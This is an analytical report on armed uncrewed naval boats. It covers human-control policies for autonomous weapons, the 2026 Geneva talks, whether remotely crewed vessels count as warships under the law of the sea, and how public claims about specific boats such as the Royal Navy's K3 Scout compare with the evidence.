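As a NATO member, Turkey shares the alliance's 2021 principles on AI, which call for appropriate levels of judgment and care, and for clear human responsibility. A navy could follow these principles with a boat that fires by itself, because a commander can be responsible for an attack without having seen the target. Turkey's former procurement chief described a stricter arrangement, in which an operator would decide on ULAQ's use of weapons, but the statement covered only one planned version of that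 boat.

Both countries also accepted a set of limits in May 2023, when a UN expert group on autonomous weapons adopted its report by consensus. Under the report, states should, where necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. The ten-minute approval already limits the type of target, the time and the area. The officer could also limit the scale by allowing only one attack per approval.

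These are diplomatic commitments, and a crew would need more precise orders. An operator of a ULAQ or a Protector could not tell from any of them how many seconds to wait, or what to do with an approval after the link fails.

### Singapore and South Korea

In 2021 Singapore's defence ministry adopted the principles that military AI should be responsible, reliable, robust and safe. These principles do not require a person to approve each attack. Singapore's armed boats patrol waters crowded with civilian ships, where approving fire on a whole category of craft would be especially dangerous. The navy therefore still has a strong practical reason to keep an operator in control of the weapons.

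South Korea joined Britain, the United States and four other countries in proposing draft articles on autonomous weapons to the UN expert group in 2023. The draft would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with the existing law of war and regulate the rest. Under this approach, the lawfulness of an autonomous gunboat would depend on whether its users could tell lawful targets from others and limit the harm to civilians, not on its autonomy alone.

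### The marked zone under each wording

None of these wordings clearly forbids the ten-minute approval.

| Rule or principle | Central requirement | Would it allow the ten-minute approval? |
|---|---|---|
| British policy, 2022 and 2024 | Context-appropriate human involvement | Possibly, depending on the traffic and the operator's ability to intervene |
| American directive, 2023 | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Possibly, after senior review or under an exemption |
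| NATO principles, 2021 | Clear human responsibility | Probably, if a commander answers for the result |
| UN expert group's report, 2023 | Limits on targets, time, area and scale where necessary | Probably, with a limit on the number of attacks |
| Singapore's principles, 2021 | Responsible, reliable, robust and safe AI | Unclear, because they do not cover individual approval |

Under the British and American rules, whether a ten-minute approval is acceptable depends heavily on where the boat is. It could be reasonable in a closed combat area where civilian ships have left and enemy attack boats are expected, but it would be reckless in the crowded Singapore Strait. An official applying the British standard honestly should reject it there, but the standard does not specify how dense traffic must be before such an approval becomes unacceptable.

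The rules would also allow some much worse versions of the case, in which the officer marks a circle 10 miles wide, approves fire for a whole night, or defines the target as "any unidentified craft". Each change weakens the link between what the officer saw and what the gun hits. At some point the officer's involvement would no longer be appropriate or meaningful, but sensible officials could easily disagree about where that point lies.

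A marked zone also has a technical weakness that these policies address only through general requirements for reliability. The software locates the circle from the boat's own position. If an enemy sends false satellite signals that shift that position by 2 nautical miles, the software will guard a circle that barely touches the one the officer checked. This can happen even if the officer approved the zone carefully and limited it properly.

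In an accident on land, software may have made a similar mistake by selecting the right type of target in the wrong country. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia instead. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military had discussed a theory that the drones locked on to the Latvian facility by themselves, possibly after jamming disrupted them.

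### Does flexible wording rule anything out?

Defenders of flexible wording point out that no single rule can fit every weapon. A requirement to approve each shot would suit a harbour patrol, but it would ban the automatic missile defences that crewed warships already carry. Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* argues that fast missiles, jamming and drone swarms can leave no time for a person to judge each threat. People would instead set limits beforehand, watch the system and step in if something went wrong.

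Frank Kendall, then the US Air Force secretary, said of fighting a computer-controlled enemy, "If the human being is in the loop, you will lose," according to Breaking Defense. He was talking about human reaction time, which matters much more when a missile is 20 seconds away than when a speedboat is two minutes away.

The UK Ministry of Defence adds that states would struggle to agree on technical definitions of autonomy, and that new technology could soon make them obsolete. It therefore prefers to describe how people should use such weapons. The concern about definitions is fair, since a rule written for machine guns might not cover a boat that launches eight loitering munitions, while a rule about human control would still apply.

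*Killing By Code*, published by Drone Wars UK, a group that campaigns against armed drones, calls the British wording "vague to the point of meaninglessness". There is a good deal of truth in this, because a rule that forbids "inappropriate" conduct without defining it gives the most freedom to whoever applies it, which in Britain is the ministry that also wants the weapon. The ministry has an ethics panel that includes outside experts, but a senior ministry official chairs it and it only gives advice. As of June 2022, the panel had played no part in the policy on autonomous weapons.

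The success of automatic missile defences is weak evidence that software can safely choose which boats to fire on. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, notes that navies and armies have so far used self-targeting systems mainly against missiles and military aircraft, where civilians are mostly absent. Unlike a missile, a fast boat heading for a warship may have civilians aboard and an innocent reason for its course.

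The risk also depends on how specifically a weapon's targets are described. The Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone, uses its camera to look for 47 preset categories of military equipment, as well as infantry, according to the Financial Times. That is far more specific than "any craft above 25 knots", although a longer list is safer only if the software reliably recognises everything on it. Both descriptions would fit the phrase "pre-approved target type", so a policy that used only that phrase would miss most of the difference in risk.

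Governments could keep flexible standards and add some fixed limits for particular settings. For example, a navy could require individual approval for any attack on a vessel with people aboard, except in a declared combat area. It could also limit how long each approval lasts and how large a zone it covers, and have every approval lapse when the communications link fails. A commander could still use automatic defences against missiles and drones. Governments could disclose that the limits exist but keep the exact numbers secret, like other rules of engagement.

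Such a limit would mean losing some opportunities to fire. An enemy that learned about it could put a person on each attack boat, or jam the link just before an assault. Those risks are a reason to allow exceptions in declared combat areas, but a weaker reason to have no fixed limits on peacetime patrols, where most armed USVs are likely to spend most of their time.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

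Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, they agreed to spend two more years developing these rules. The agreement leaves open whether the rules will be legally binding, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026).

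About 100 countries wanted binding rules, and Farge names the United States, Russia and Israel among the large arms producers that opposed them. Before the meeting, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on limits to machines that can kill without human control. Their proposal failed, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and the states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

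Neither account gives the positions of Britain, Turkey, Singapore or South Korea in the final talks. The November agreement is compatible with Britain's 2022 policy, which favoured shared norms and good practice developed through the same UN forum. It is also compatible with Turkey's earlier caution, since it commits no state to a treaty.

The convention works by consensus, so one member can block a text that all the others support. Some formal meetings during the week were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and negotiators spent hours of the last night on a handful of words. Any text the convention adopts will probably be close to what the most reluctant states already accept. For armed boats, that could mean the limits on targets, time, area and scale from the 2023 expert report, perhaps in firmer language.

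Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a separate process outside the convention. A smaller group of states could then write stricter rules without waiting for consensus, such as requiring approval for each attack on a crewed vessel. But the treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and Israel and the United States would be unlikely to join because they opposed binding rules in Geneva.

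## How the law of the sea and of naval warfare applies to a boat with no crew

While the Geneva talks continue, two older bodies of law apply to armed boats. The law of the sea, mostly set out in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), covers where ships may go and who may interfere with them. The law of naval warfare covers attacks and captures at sea. Diplomats wrote the main treaties for ships with people aboard, so lawyers disagree about whether a USV can be a warship, though they disagree much less about what a person must do before firing from one.

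### Why it matters whether a boat is a warship

In wartime, warships have belligerent rights, meaning rights to take part in hostilities at sea. The U.S. Navy's *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022) lists eight, including the rights to search merchant ships, capture vessels, enforce a blockade and demand that enemy forces surrender. Opinio Juris' *Rescue at Sea in Armed Conflict* (2025) explains that, in the accepted view, only warships have these rights.

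An uncrewed boat's legal status also has consequences in peacetime. *From technology to law*, a legal article on sea drones, compares a boat classed as a warship with one classed as a weapon.

| Situation | Warship | Weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Another state wants to board or seize it in peacetime | It is immune | It may be immune if it serves a government, but not because of its class |
| It crosses another state's territorial sea | It has a right of innocent passage | It has no right of passage |
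| Another state attacks it | This may be an armed attack that permits self-defence | This may be unlawful force, but is not in itself an armed attack |
| Its navy wants to search ships or enforce a blockade | It has the right, but needs people to carry out a search | It has no such right of its own |
| Its navy wants to attack an enemy warship | It may attack | The state may use it as it would use a torpedo |

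A navy could therefore still use an armed boat in battle if the boat were classed as a weapon rather than a warship. Ukraine sank the Russian cruiser Moskva in 2022 with missiles fired from land, and a missile battery is not a warship either. The lack of warship status would matter more on long patrols, where a boat may need to pass through foreign waters or stop a merchant ship.

A dispute over immunity arose in December 2016, when a Chinese warship seized an American underwater drone that was working with the survey ship USNS Bowditch. The United States called the drone a "sovereign immune vessel" and got it back about five days later, according to Schmitt and Goddard. The US Navy now claims immunity for all its uncrewed craft as state property, whether or not it has designated them as ships.

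The Lowy Institute's *South China Sea’s next legal frontier* asks whether a warship with nobody aboard can claim a right of self-defence. A crew under attack may have to fire to save their lives, but an operator ashore would be firing to save equipment. This difference is a good reason to give the operator stricter orders on opening fire, even if the law treats both crewed and uncrewed vessels as warships.

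### Can a crew on shore make a boat a warship?

Article 29 of UNCLOS defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces and carries their markings. A commissioned officer must command it, and it must be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". Britain and Singapore have joined UNCLOS, but Israel, Turkey and the United States have not. The United States regards most of the treaty as customary law, which binds states that have not joined (Parmley and Pedrozo, *New Edition of The Commander’s Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*, Lieber Institute, 2022).

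A USV can easily meet most of this definition, since a navy can own and mark it and an officer can command it by radio. The dispute is mainly about whether a boat is "manned" if its crew is somewhere else.

The US Navy's Handbook allows an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) to become a commissioned ship if a disciplined crew mans it "by remote or other means". The Newport Manual, a guide written by an international group of experts and published by the US Naval War College, also accepts remote crews.

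One of its authors, the German law professor Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, defends this view in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein*. The definition grew out of an 1856 ban on privateering, the practice of licensing private ships to attack an enemy. Privateers often hired criminals, so the rules were meant to ensure that people who used force at sea were under military discipline. On this argument, sailors driving a boat from Portsmouth serve that purpose just as well as sailors aboard it.

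*From technology to law* draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. It accepts that the commander may be ashore, because a person can give orders from anywhere, but argues that the crew must be aboard, even if they only operate the guns. RSIS (2024), a research institute in Singapore, agrees that drones cannot meet the crew requirement. It adds that Article 94 of UNCLOS requires ships to have crews, so a drone may not count as a ship at all, and recommends deciding case by case. Schmitt and Goddard, in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems* (2017), also considered warship status unlikely, but did not conclude that using such craft was necessarily unlawful.

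The ordinary meaning of "manned" supports the opponents, but the people who drafted the definition surely pictured the commander aboard too. If an officer can command the vessel by radio, it is hard to explain why a crew cannot man it the same way.

The argument from discipline is weaker when the decision to use force is automated. According to the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025), even a vessel operating "independently of human decision-making" may have its commander and crew elsewhere. Discipline is useful because it governs the people who decide to use force, so a disciplined crew ashore has much less influence over an automated decision.

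Navies with many USVs also benefit from the wider definition. *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, published by the Chinese think tank SCSPI, accuses the United States of trying to make law by itself. One navy's handbook can't bind other states, though it is evidence of that state's view of the law.

The wider definition met considerable opposition among experts updating the San Remo Manual, the 1994 guide that shaped many navies' rules, according to Heintschel von Heinegg, who has since left that group. IIHL's *San Remo Manual update process launched at the Institute* reports that the update restarted with a new expert meeting in September 2025. CIMSEC's *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships* calls the legal status of these vessels uncertain, which is probably right for now.

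### Explosive boats and boats launched from warships

The Newport Manual treats the expendable explosive boats used by Russia and Ukraine as weapons, not warships. By that reasoning, the Albatros-S would presumably be a weapon too. *From technology to law* objects that Article 29 does not mention whether a vessel is expendable. Ukraine usually describes its Maguras as drones or weapons, and there is no public sign that it has designated them as warships.

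The distinction between a warship and a weapon can be awkward to apply because the same boat might qualify as a warship on one mission and as a weapon on another. The Saronic Corsair, for example, is a modular boat that can do surveillance as well as attack. On 12–13 July 2026, US forces used three Corsairs as one-way attack boats against an Iranian naval base, hitting a midget submarine, according to ExecutiveGov. It was the first American use of USVs in combat.

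Parmley and Pedrozo write that a USV used to fight must either be designated a warship or be launched from one as its extension. The Newport Manual similarly notes that navies already use small craft for attacks and searches without formally designating them as warships.

Treating an uncrewed boat as an extension of the warship that launched it would work for the K3 that the Royal Navy launched from HMS Stirling Castle. It would not obviously cover a ULAQ controlled from a minivan on the coast, because no warship launched it. It is also unclear how the idea would apply to a boat whose warship had sunk.

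### What the attacker has to check

Whatever the boat's status, anyone who plans or carries out an attack from it must do everything feasible to confirm that the target is military. They must choose weapons and tactics that limit harm to civilians, and must not attack if that harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. If the target turns out to be protected, they must cancel the attack.

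Identifying targets is in some ways easier at sea than on land. There are fewer people, radar can pick out a large ship from far away, and many ships broadcast their identity. The attacker also usually judges a vessel as a whole instead of each person aboard, which McLaughlin (2025) calls a "platform-based" approach in *Some current (and enduring) challenges in the application and interpretation*. An enemy warship is a lawful target unless it has surrendered, so the operator doesn't need to work out which sailors are armed.

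Merchant ships are much harder to judge. They are generally protected, but can lose that protection through acts such as carrying military supplies for the enemy or resisting a search. At the start of 2025 there were about 112,500 ships of at least 100 gross tons, registered in more than 150 countries, according to *Waging warfare at sea* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2026).

The ICRC's *The humanity compass* (2025) notes that the links between a merchant ship, its flag state, its owners and its crew have also changed greatly since states developed the law. A ship's flag may therefore reveal little about whom it works for. A crewed warship can send a boarding party to inspect the cargo, but a USV has to wait for one to arrive from elsewhere.

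Transponder signals are less useful for identifying ships in wartime. A warship may lawfully disguise itself as a merchant ship until it attacks, so a ship sending a civilian signal may be a warship. A merchant crew may also switch off its transponder or send a false position to avoid being attacked, so a missing or false signal does not prove that a ship is hostile. Software can flag a mismatch, such as a radar contact 3 miles from the position its transponder gives, but a person still has to find out why.

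Small coastal fishing boats have special protection as long as they do not help the enemy. Many carry no transponder, and some look like attack craft. The law requires feasible precautions, so a USV's operator, who is in no personal danger, arguably has to be more patient than a crew under threat. That argument is weaker if the USV is protecting a ship full of people.

### Cancelling an attack without a data link

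The duty to cancel an attack requires a commander to consider how much could change before impact. More can usually change while an attack boat approaches its target than while a much faster missile does. The duty does not ban weapons that nobody can recall, since navies have long used torpedoes.

*From technology to law* suggests that uncrewed boats should disarm within an hour of losing contact, and that one-way boats should disarm after missing their target. It adapts these rules from a 1907 treaty on naval mines, which requires drifting contact mines to become harmless within an hour after their users lose control of them, and torpedoes to become harmless if they miss.

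An hour is a sensible limit for a drifting boat but far too long for one on an attack run. At 40 knots, the boat could travel 40 nautical miles in that time and hit the wrong ship long before it had to disarm. Letting a boat continue only within the last mile would be a much tighter limit.

### Rescuing survivors

The Second Geneva Convention requires both sides, after a battle at sea, to take all possible measures without delay to search for and collect shipwrecked people. The duty falls on the state, so sending a boat with no crew does not remove it. But the state may be able to do very little, because a small uncrewed gunboat can't lift people from the water and a one-way attack boat is destroyed in its own attack.

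If a USV sinks a patrol boat 60 nautical miles from the nearest friendly ship, that ship would take three hours to arrive at 20 knots. In water at 10–15 °C, people without protective suits may be exhausted or unconscious within one or two hours. A commander could prepare by keeping a ship closer, fitting the USV with life rafts it can release, or arranging to alert a rescue service.

In peacetime guidance, the British Ministry of Defence tells remote operators who learn of people in distress to inform the authorities and, in some cases, to hold the boat in position as a communications hub for rescuers. Operators do not breach the duty to assist merely because the boat cannot take people aboard. The same steps would be useful after an attack, but a navy that planned the sinking had time to arrange more help than one that came across an accident.

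Rescuers also need protection, because an uncrewed gunboat might mistake a fast lifeboat heading towards survivors for an attacker. The International Maritime Rescue Federation said it was contributing to the San Remo update and planned to publish guidance in 2026 for rescue organisations working during armed conflict.

### Weapons reviews and software updates

A weapons review is a state's legal check on a new weapon before use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit using the weapon in some or all circumstances. Britain has joined the protocol. Israel, Turkey and the United States have not, although the United States still reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

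*From technology to law* concludes that armed sea drones are weapons and therefore need review under Article 36. Even if the boat were classed as a warship, its guns, missiles and targeting software would still need review.

An ordinary machine gun on a remote mount should pass review fairly easily, because navies already use the same gun on crewed ships. Software that chooses targets is harder to review because its accuracy depends on where the boat is. Reviewers could approve a detector for a closed war zone but not for a busy harbour, where most of its alerts would be false.

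Article 36 does not specify how much a weapon must change before it counts as new. A reasonable test is whether an update could change what the weapon hits or whether a person can stop it. The table applies that test to some typical updates.

| Update | New legal review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a label on the chart display | Probably not | It does not affect the use of force |
| Steadying the gun better in waves | Probably not, but it needs testing | The operator still chooses the target |
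| Retraining the software that labels boats | Yes, if the operator or the gun relies on the labels | It may start to mistake different boats for enemies |
| Letting an attack boat continue after losing its link | Yes | Nobody can cancel the attack |
| Letting software choose targets in a marked zone | Yes | Software takes over a decision from a person |

A navy at war may want to retrain its software every few weeks, which could be too often for a full review each time. Its lawyers could approve a range of changes in advance, such as any update that keeps false alarms below 5% on an agreed set of tests and doesn't change what the boat does when it loses its communications link. Moving the boat to a different sea should still prompt another review, even if the software hasn't changed, because the local fishing boats may look different.

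### Who answers for a wrong attack

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, wherever they are. If its armed uncrewed boat fires on a ferry, the state may owe compensation even if the boat's pilot is in Portsmouth, its weapons operator is on a frigate, and the officer who approved the attack is at a headquarters.

Criminal guilt is personal and usually harder to establish. An operator who knowingly fires on a ferry commits a war crime, but one who makes an honest mistake after careful checks normally does not. Commanders can also be guilty if they knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing crimes and did not try to stop them.

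When the work is spread across three places, each person can easily rely on someone else's check. The officer may have trusted the operator's description, and the operator may have trusted the software's label. The pilot may have put the boat where the camera showed only the ferry's bow. Perhaps nobody committed a crime, even though the attack should never have happened.

Under the US Navy's Handbook, only military commanders and personnel may direct and carry out belligerent acts, whether or not the platform has a crew. A contractor could therefore repair the boat or advise its crew, but should not decide to fire. *From technology to law* also argues that contractors alone cannot supply the disciplined crew a warship needs.

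Putting someone aboard can make responsibility less clear. Two US Navy officers writing in Lawfare ask whether a civilian mariner who can override a military USV's orders would change the vessel's legal status, and how the override would affect the remote commander's responsibility. A civilian would probably not help the boat qualify as a warship, because the definition requires military discipline. The commander should still answer for their orders and for leaving it unclear when the civilian could override them.

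A navy could make responsibility much clearer by naming one officer for each attack and recording what that officer saw, which software version was running and when the approval ended. It would need to store the record away from the boat, since a one-way attack would destroy any copy on board.

### How Britain classifies its boats

In Britain, a registration committee decides whether each uncrewed military craft is a "vessel" or "equipment", according to the Defence Maritime Regulator's 2024 guide. It considers the craft's size, speed, autonomy, role, weapons and how it looks to other sailors. A craft that works far from its operator or with little human control needs more evidence that it is safe.

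Vessels normally go on the Defence Shipping Register and must have a named "accountable person", who is responsible for showing that they meet the regulations. This person's role concerns safety, and the guide does not make them responsible for approving attacks. Vessels must also follow the international collision regulations (COLREGs), and the regulator decides case by case whether equipment must follow them too.

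"Vessel" and "equipment" do not correspond exactly to warship and weapon. A registered vessel can fly the White Ensign, the flag of British warships, which would help it meet the markings requirement in Article 29. But the guide does not settle whether a remote crew meets the rest of the article's definition of a warship. It refers people with doubts about a craft's legal status to the navy's lawyers. The ministry was also awaiting legal advice on whether an unresponsive craft is a vessel or equipment under salvage law. The answer could affect a boat adrift after losing its link.

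In May 2024 the Australian Naval Classification Authority (2024) issued more specialised rules in a manual for large uncrewed surface vessels, with a separate chapter on combat systems. Its classification manual calls such craft "naval vessels", a broader category than warships, so it also leaves open whether they qualify as warships under Article 29.

British ministers have promised to change the rules but have not said what the final system will be. In October 2025 the defence minister, Luke Pollard, told Parliament that the regulator was developing several options, to be presented by April 2026 (*Navy*, 2025). All of them would use the navy's exemptions from shipping law to support autonomous vessels. In July 2026 Pollard said that a bill before Parliament would help the ministry test uncrewed systems under special rules, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK reviewing rules that slow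 drone testing, MPs told*.

The Society of Maritime Industries complains that naval USVs have needed full commercial certification before going to sea, even in controlled waters, and that this adds months to projects. Its members have a commercial interest in lighter rules, and organised tests can still go wrong, as the accidents off California showed. Certification could reasonably be simpler for a slow, unarmed boat in a closed area than for a fast one carrying ammunition.

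According to Allison, Pollard answered in September 2026 that this work was continuing. In that answer, he did not name a chosen option, give a completion date or explain whether Britain would treat its armed USVs as warships. The Royal Navy commissioned its squadron of uncrewed boats two months later.

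## How claims of autonomy compare with practice

The Royal Navy's new 1st Autonomous Squadron has about 180 people, Bahtic reports. The name has some basis, because crews can program a Rattler boat's route in advance. But a reader could easily take the name to mean that the boats need few people or choose their own targets.

Five questions help to test a claim like this:

1. Which task does the word "autonomous" describe?
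2. Has anyone shown the boat doing that task, or is it only planned?
3. Who was at the controls?
4. Was there traffic, rough water, jamming or an opponent trying to win?
5. Who reported the result, and do they gain from a good one?

Makers and ministries know their boats better than outsiders do, so their statements still count as evidence. A specific statement that someone could later check is stronger evidence than a general one. An admission that makes a product sound less impressive, such as BAE's statement that an operator would make the final decision to fire from its P950, is stronger still.

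### Seagull, ULAQ and Albatros-S

Elbit calls the Seagull "fully autonomous", but its specific claims are about navigation. It says the boat follows the collision rules in heavy traffic and can finish a mission without its control station. Both claims are plausible for minehunting, where a boat runs long, straight search lines at a steady speed. In the best-described demonstration, two people in London operated the boat off Israel. This tested the satellite link, but outsiders could learn very little from it about what the boat could do alone. Elbit has published nothing to show that "fully autonomous" applies to the boat's weapons.

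The shipyard Ares says ULAQ has a "fully autonomous mode" as well as direct control by an operator. This could be true even if operators nearly always drive the boat by hand. Operators ashore controlled ULAQ during its 2021 missile test, and Qatar's coast guard also runs its boats from the shore. These cases don't show an autonomous mode in use, though they don't rule one out.

Aselsan says the Albatros-S can continue its task without communications or satellite navigation. Testing this would require jamming both and seeing whether the boat still reached the right ship. In the 2023 sinking, a control station supplied the target, and the December 2025 test relied on a data link through an aircraft. Aselsan has good evidence that its boats can move as a group, but it has not publicly shown that one can finish an attack alone.

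### Rattler

In its October account of the escort trial off Scotland, the Royal Navy (2025) called the boats "autonomous" in one paragraph and said in the next that people "remotely-piloted" five of them. The two descriptions are compatible if "autonomous" refers to what the software can do and "remotely-piloted" to how the boats were controlled that week. "Remotely piloted" describes the trial better, since each boat had its own pilot.

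The navy also wrote that the boats "swarmed" around HMS Tyne. Five boats, each with its own pilot, can crowd round a ship without exchanging data, so the word is not evidence that software coordinated them.

Five months later, the Royal Navy's *Navy to buy 20 uncrewed boats as testbeds for future operations* (2026) described the same exercise more plainly, referring to "remotely-controlled vessels" off Scotland. On the same page, the defence minister Luke Pollard promised that "autonomous vessels" would protect British waters, but he was describing a future fleet rather than the exercise.

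### The K3 Scout and the Strait of Hormuz

The Strait of Hormuz is the narrow way out of the Persian Gulf, and about a fifth of the world's oil passes through it. Fighting began there at the end of February 2026. By late June, an estimated 450 merchant ships were stuck in the Gulf (Royal Navy, 2026).

On 11 March the navy announced that it would buy 20 K3 Scouts for £12.3 million, or £615,000 each, under Project Beehive. It called them testbeds in the announcement's headline and promised an "immediate operational capability" in the text. Captain Adam Ballard, who was responsible for the project, expected a boat to be operational within a few months.

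In April the British and French leaders held a meeting in Paris about a multinational mission to reassure merchant crews and clear mines from the Strait of Hormuz. The force would deploy only after the parties had agreed peace, according to Hilotin's *Europe's Navy Eyes Hormuz*. On 12 May John Healey, then defence secretary, announced Britain's contribution. It included minehunting equipment, Typhoon jets, the destroyer HMS Dragon and "high-speed, autonomous Kraken drone boats", according to the UK government's *UK to contribute drones, jets and warship to Multinational Mission*. The government said the mission would begin only "when conditions allow", and that British forces would take part only "should they be required".

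As the news spread, reports gave less weight to those conditions. That month UK Defence Journal called the boats' role in the mission the "first operational deployment" of the navy's autonomous surface craft. NOSI's *Royal Navy USVs to be deployed for potential operational debut*, a summary of a report by the news site Navy Lookout, kept "potential" in its headline but said the ministry had confirmed that the navy "will send" the boats to the Gulf.

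The ministry's wording also changed. In May, it said the boats would allow "the multinational force" to sense, track, identify and defeat threats. In June, its Defence Investment Plan referred to fast autonomous boats to "sense, track, identify, and defeat potential threats", which makes it sound as if the boats, rather than the force as a whole, would do all four.

### Whether the K3s deployed

On 23 June, James Anderson of the defence firm QinetiQ said the company had been "heavily involved" in getting the navy ready to put K3s into the strait, according to Dee's Janes report *Royal Navy and QinetiQ preparing Kraken K3 Scout USV for deployment*. QinetiQ had run trials in Portsmouth to connect the boats to the navy's command and control systems. Dee still wrote that the boats would "potentially" deploy.

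Two ships from the May list or its supporting plans did sail. The support ship RFA Lyme Bay left Gibraltar in late May for a mission that the Royal Navy's *RFA Lyme Bay departs Gibraltar with array of minehunting kit* (2026) calls "potential". According to Janes, her cargo was a range of minehunting systems, including uncrewed boats, underwater vehicles and dive boats. The navy's June list had at least two classes of uncrewed boat, for towing sensors and launching small submersibles. The list was incomplete, but these boats were for finding mines, and nothing in it suggests K3s. HMS Dragon went east of Suez and was back in Portsmouth by 12 October, when Naval Today's *UK's Type 45 destroyer returns home after Middle East mission* (2026) still called the Hormuz mission "proposed".

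In August a problem emerged with the K3s' cameras. TWZ's *Chinese Components In Royal Navy’s New Drone Boat Raise Cyber Security Concerns*, citing The Telegraph, reports that Chinese-made parts in them had been sending short "heartbeat" messages to an address in China, and that the ministry cut the cameras off from the internet. The ministry confirmed an issue with a K3 subsystem but found no evidence that anyone had accessed or transmitted its data. Kraken said an audit had closed any weaknesses. The Telegraph's source said preparations for the Gulf had already taken place and that "we have lost confidence in the platform". At the time, the boats were still "due to be deployed" for use by British special forces.

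The camera problem may have caused a delay, but the multinational mission itself had still not begun on 26 October because the fighting had not stopped. Iran's deputy foreign minister had also warned of a "decisive and immediate response" to any warship in the strait. At the commissioning ceremony on 5 November, the squadron's commander, Helen Coxon, said, "Our job now is to put these vessels to work." Four days later, Fox and Lion relayed a BBC report that the boats' first operational deployment was expected in the coming months.

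The K3s had therefore almost certainly not deployed openly to Hormuz by early November, and there were no public reports of them there up to early December. A secret deployment is possible, particularly with special forces, whose operations British governments rarely discuss, but there is no public evidence of one.

Hilotin cites an answer in Parliament that a British autonomous minehunting capability was already working in the region. These uncrewed craft search for mines and carry no weapons for fighting other boats, but a reader who saw "autonomous", "Royal Navy" and "Gulf" in one sentence could reasonably mistake them for the K3.

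### Whether they were armed, and what they did

The Royal Navy has not publicly confirmed a gun or missile for its first 20 K3s, according to Army Recognition. Kraken advertises the boat for strikes on ships, electronic warfare and defence against drones, among other roles, and in July the Royal Navy (2026) said it could be used for "precision strikes". Its payload bay holds 600 kg of equipment, which a crew can change in about 90 minutes, but testing a weapon and training people to use it would take far longer.

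Ballard told UK Defence Journal that the navy would begin with surveillance alone, then add sensors, and fit weapons or other "effectors" last, proving each step before the next. Under that plan, one would expect a boat to be unarmed in the first months.

The four verbs in the investment plan can be checked separately against what is public:

- **Sense:** Kraken told TWZ that the K3 has four cameras for general awareness and a turning sensor ball for longer range. This part of the claim is sound.
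- **Track:** In October, Kraken and Saab announced that they had tested a prototype K3 with a Giraffe 1X radar, which detects and tracks aircraft and drones. Seapower Magazine's *Kraken and Saab UK develop pioneering autonomous ‘drone seeker’ vessel* (2026) carries the companies' press release. It is good evidence that the boat can carry such a radar, but the prototype was experimental, and there is no sign that the navy's K3s have one.
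- **Identify:** An operator can do this with the cameras. No public test shows the K3's software telling a hostile boat from a harmless one.
- **Defeat:** There is no public evidence of a British K3 firing at anything. The word need not mean a gun, because jamming a drone would also defeat it.

The verbs leave out selecting a target and authorising the attack, the two steps where a person matters most.

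The K3s carry processors that can run AI models on board. Ballard, the officer in charge, hopes the models will take over dull and dangerous work while people handle context and hard decisions. He added, "I’m not talking about a lethal autonomous weapon system." His statement is better evidence than the adjective in a press release because of his role and because he was speaking about this particular boat.

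Other details in the interview suggest how much the K3 depended on its operators. The navy had already gone through three versions of its operator course and had to rethink the control screens after real operators used them. Ballard also said satellite links do not work as well at sea as people assume, and that his team was spending a lot of time on backup communications.

The public record of what the boats have done consists of trials and displays. In 2025, before the purchase, operators in Devon piloted a K3 off Portsmouth. In July 2026 a crew pushed one out of an aircraft at 1,300 feet (about 400 metres), into seas with waves of up to 8 feet. In November, operators drove K3s around Portsmouth Harbour for guests. The first launch and recovery from a warship, announced on 2 December, was a proof-of-concept trial. According to *K3 Scout* (Σταύρου, 2026), the inflatable cradle needs no changes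 to the boat or the ship.

In May, UK Defence Journal reported that a range of host ships could carry and operate the Beehive system. More than six months passed before the navy showed a warship launching and recovering a K3. The boats could have worked from a port in the Gulf in the meantime, but using them to screen a task group at sea was still a plan.

### Type 91 and its missing launcher

Nobody has built a Type 91, so four of the five questions can't be answered yet. Nearly everything said about the ship comes from the ministry, which wants to buy it. Under the plan, a crewed ship would control it, so it would be less independent than the phrase "drone warship" suggests. Most of its autonomy would be in sailing and in looking after its own machinery for weeks.

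Thomas (2026) reported on 6 July in *Exposing the flaw in the UK's Type 91 drone ships* that the launch system these ships need might not exist. The report may be right if the launcher has to meet the ministry's 30-day requirement, since nobody appears to have demonstrated one that does, although the American firing from Ranger in 2021 showed that an uncrewed ship can launch a missile.

Governments sometimes send requests to industry to compare several products, so a request alone does not prove that no product exists. The ministry's admission about the upkeep of existing silos is stronger evidence because it weakens the case for the ministry's own ship.

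Thirty days is a hard target. Suppose each silo has a 1% chance of developing a fault on any day, and nobody can repair it at sea. The share still working after 30 days would be

0.99³⁰ ≈ 74%

A ship with 32 silos would on average have lost the use of about eight. To keep 95% of the silos working, the daily chance of a fault would have to be below about 0.17%. The ship could also carry spare missiles in extra silos or return to port more often, but both would reduce the savings that make an uncrewed ship attractive.

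Engineers may well solve the problem, since a prototype of the Type 91 is not due until 2030. For now the vessel is only a requirement. According to TWZ, most of the other uncrewed craft in the investment plan also do not exist in physical form, as far as is publicly known.

### Which claims hold up

| Claim | What public evidence supports | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Seagull is "fully autonomous" | Remote operation over a satellite link, minehunting trials | Plausible for navigation, unsupported for weapons |
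| ULAQ has a "fully autonomous mode" | Missions and a missile test run from shore | Possible, but not shown in use |
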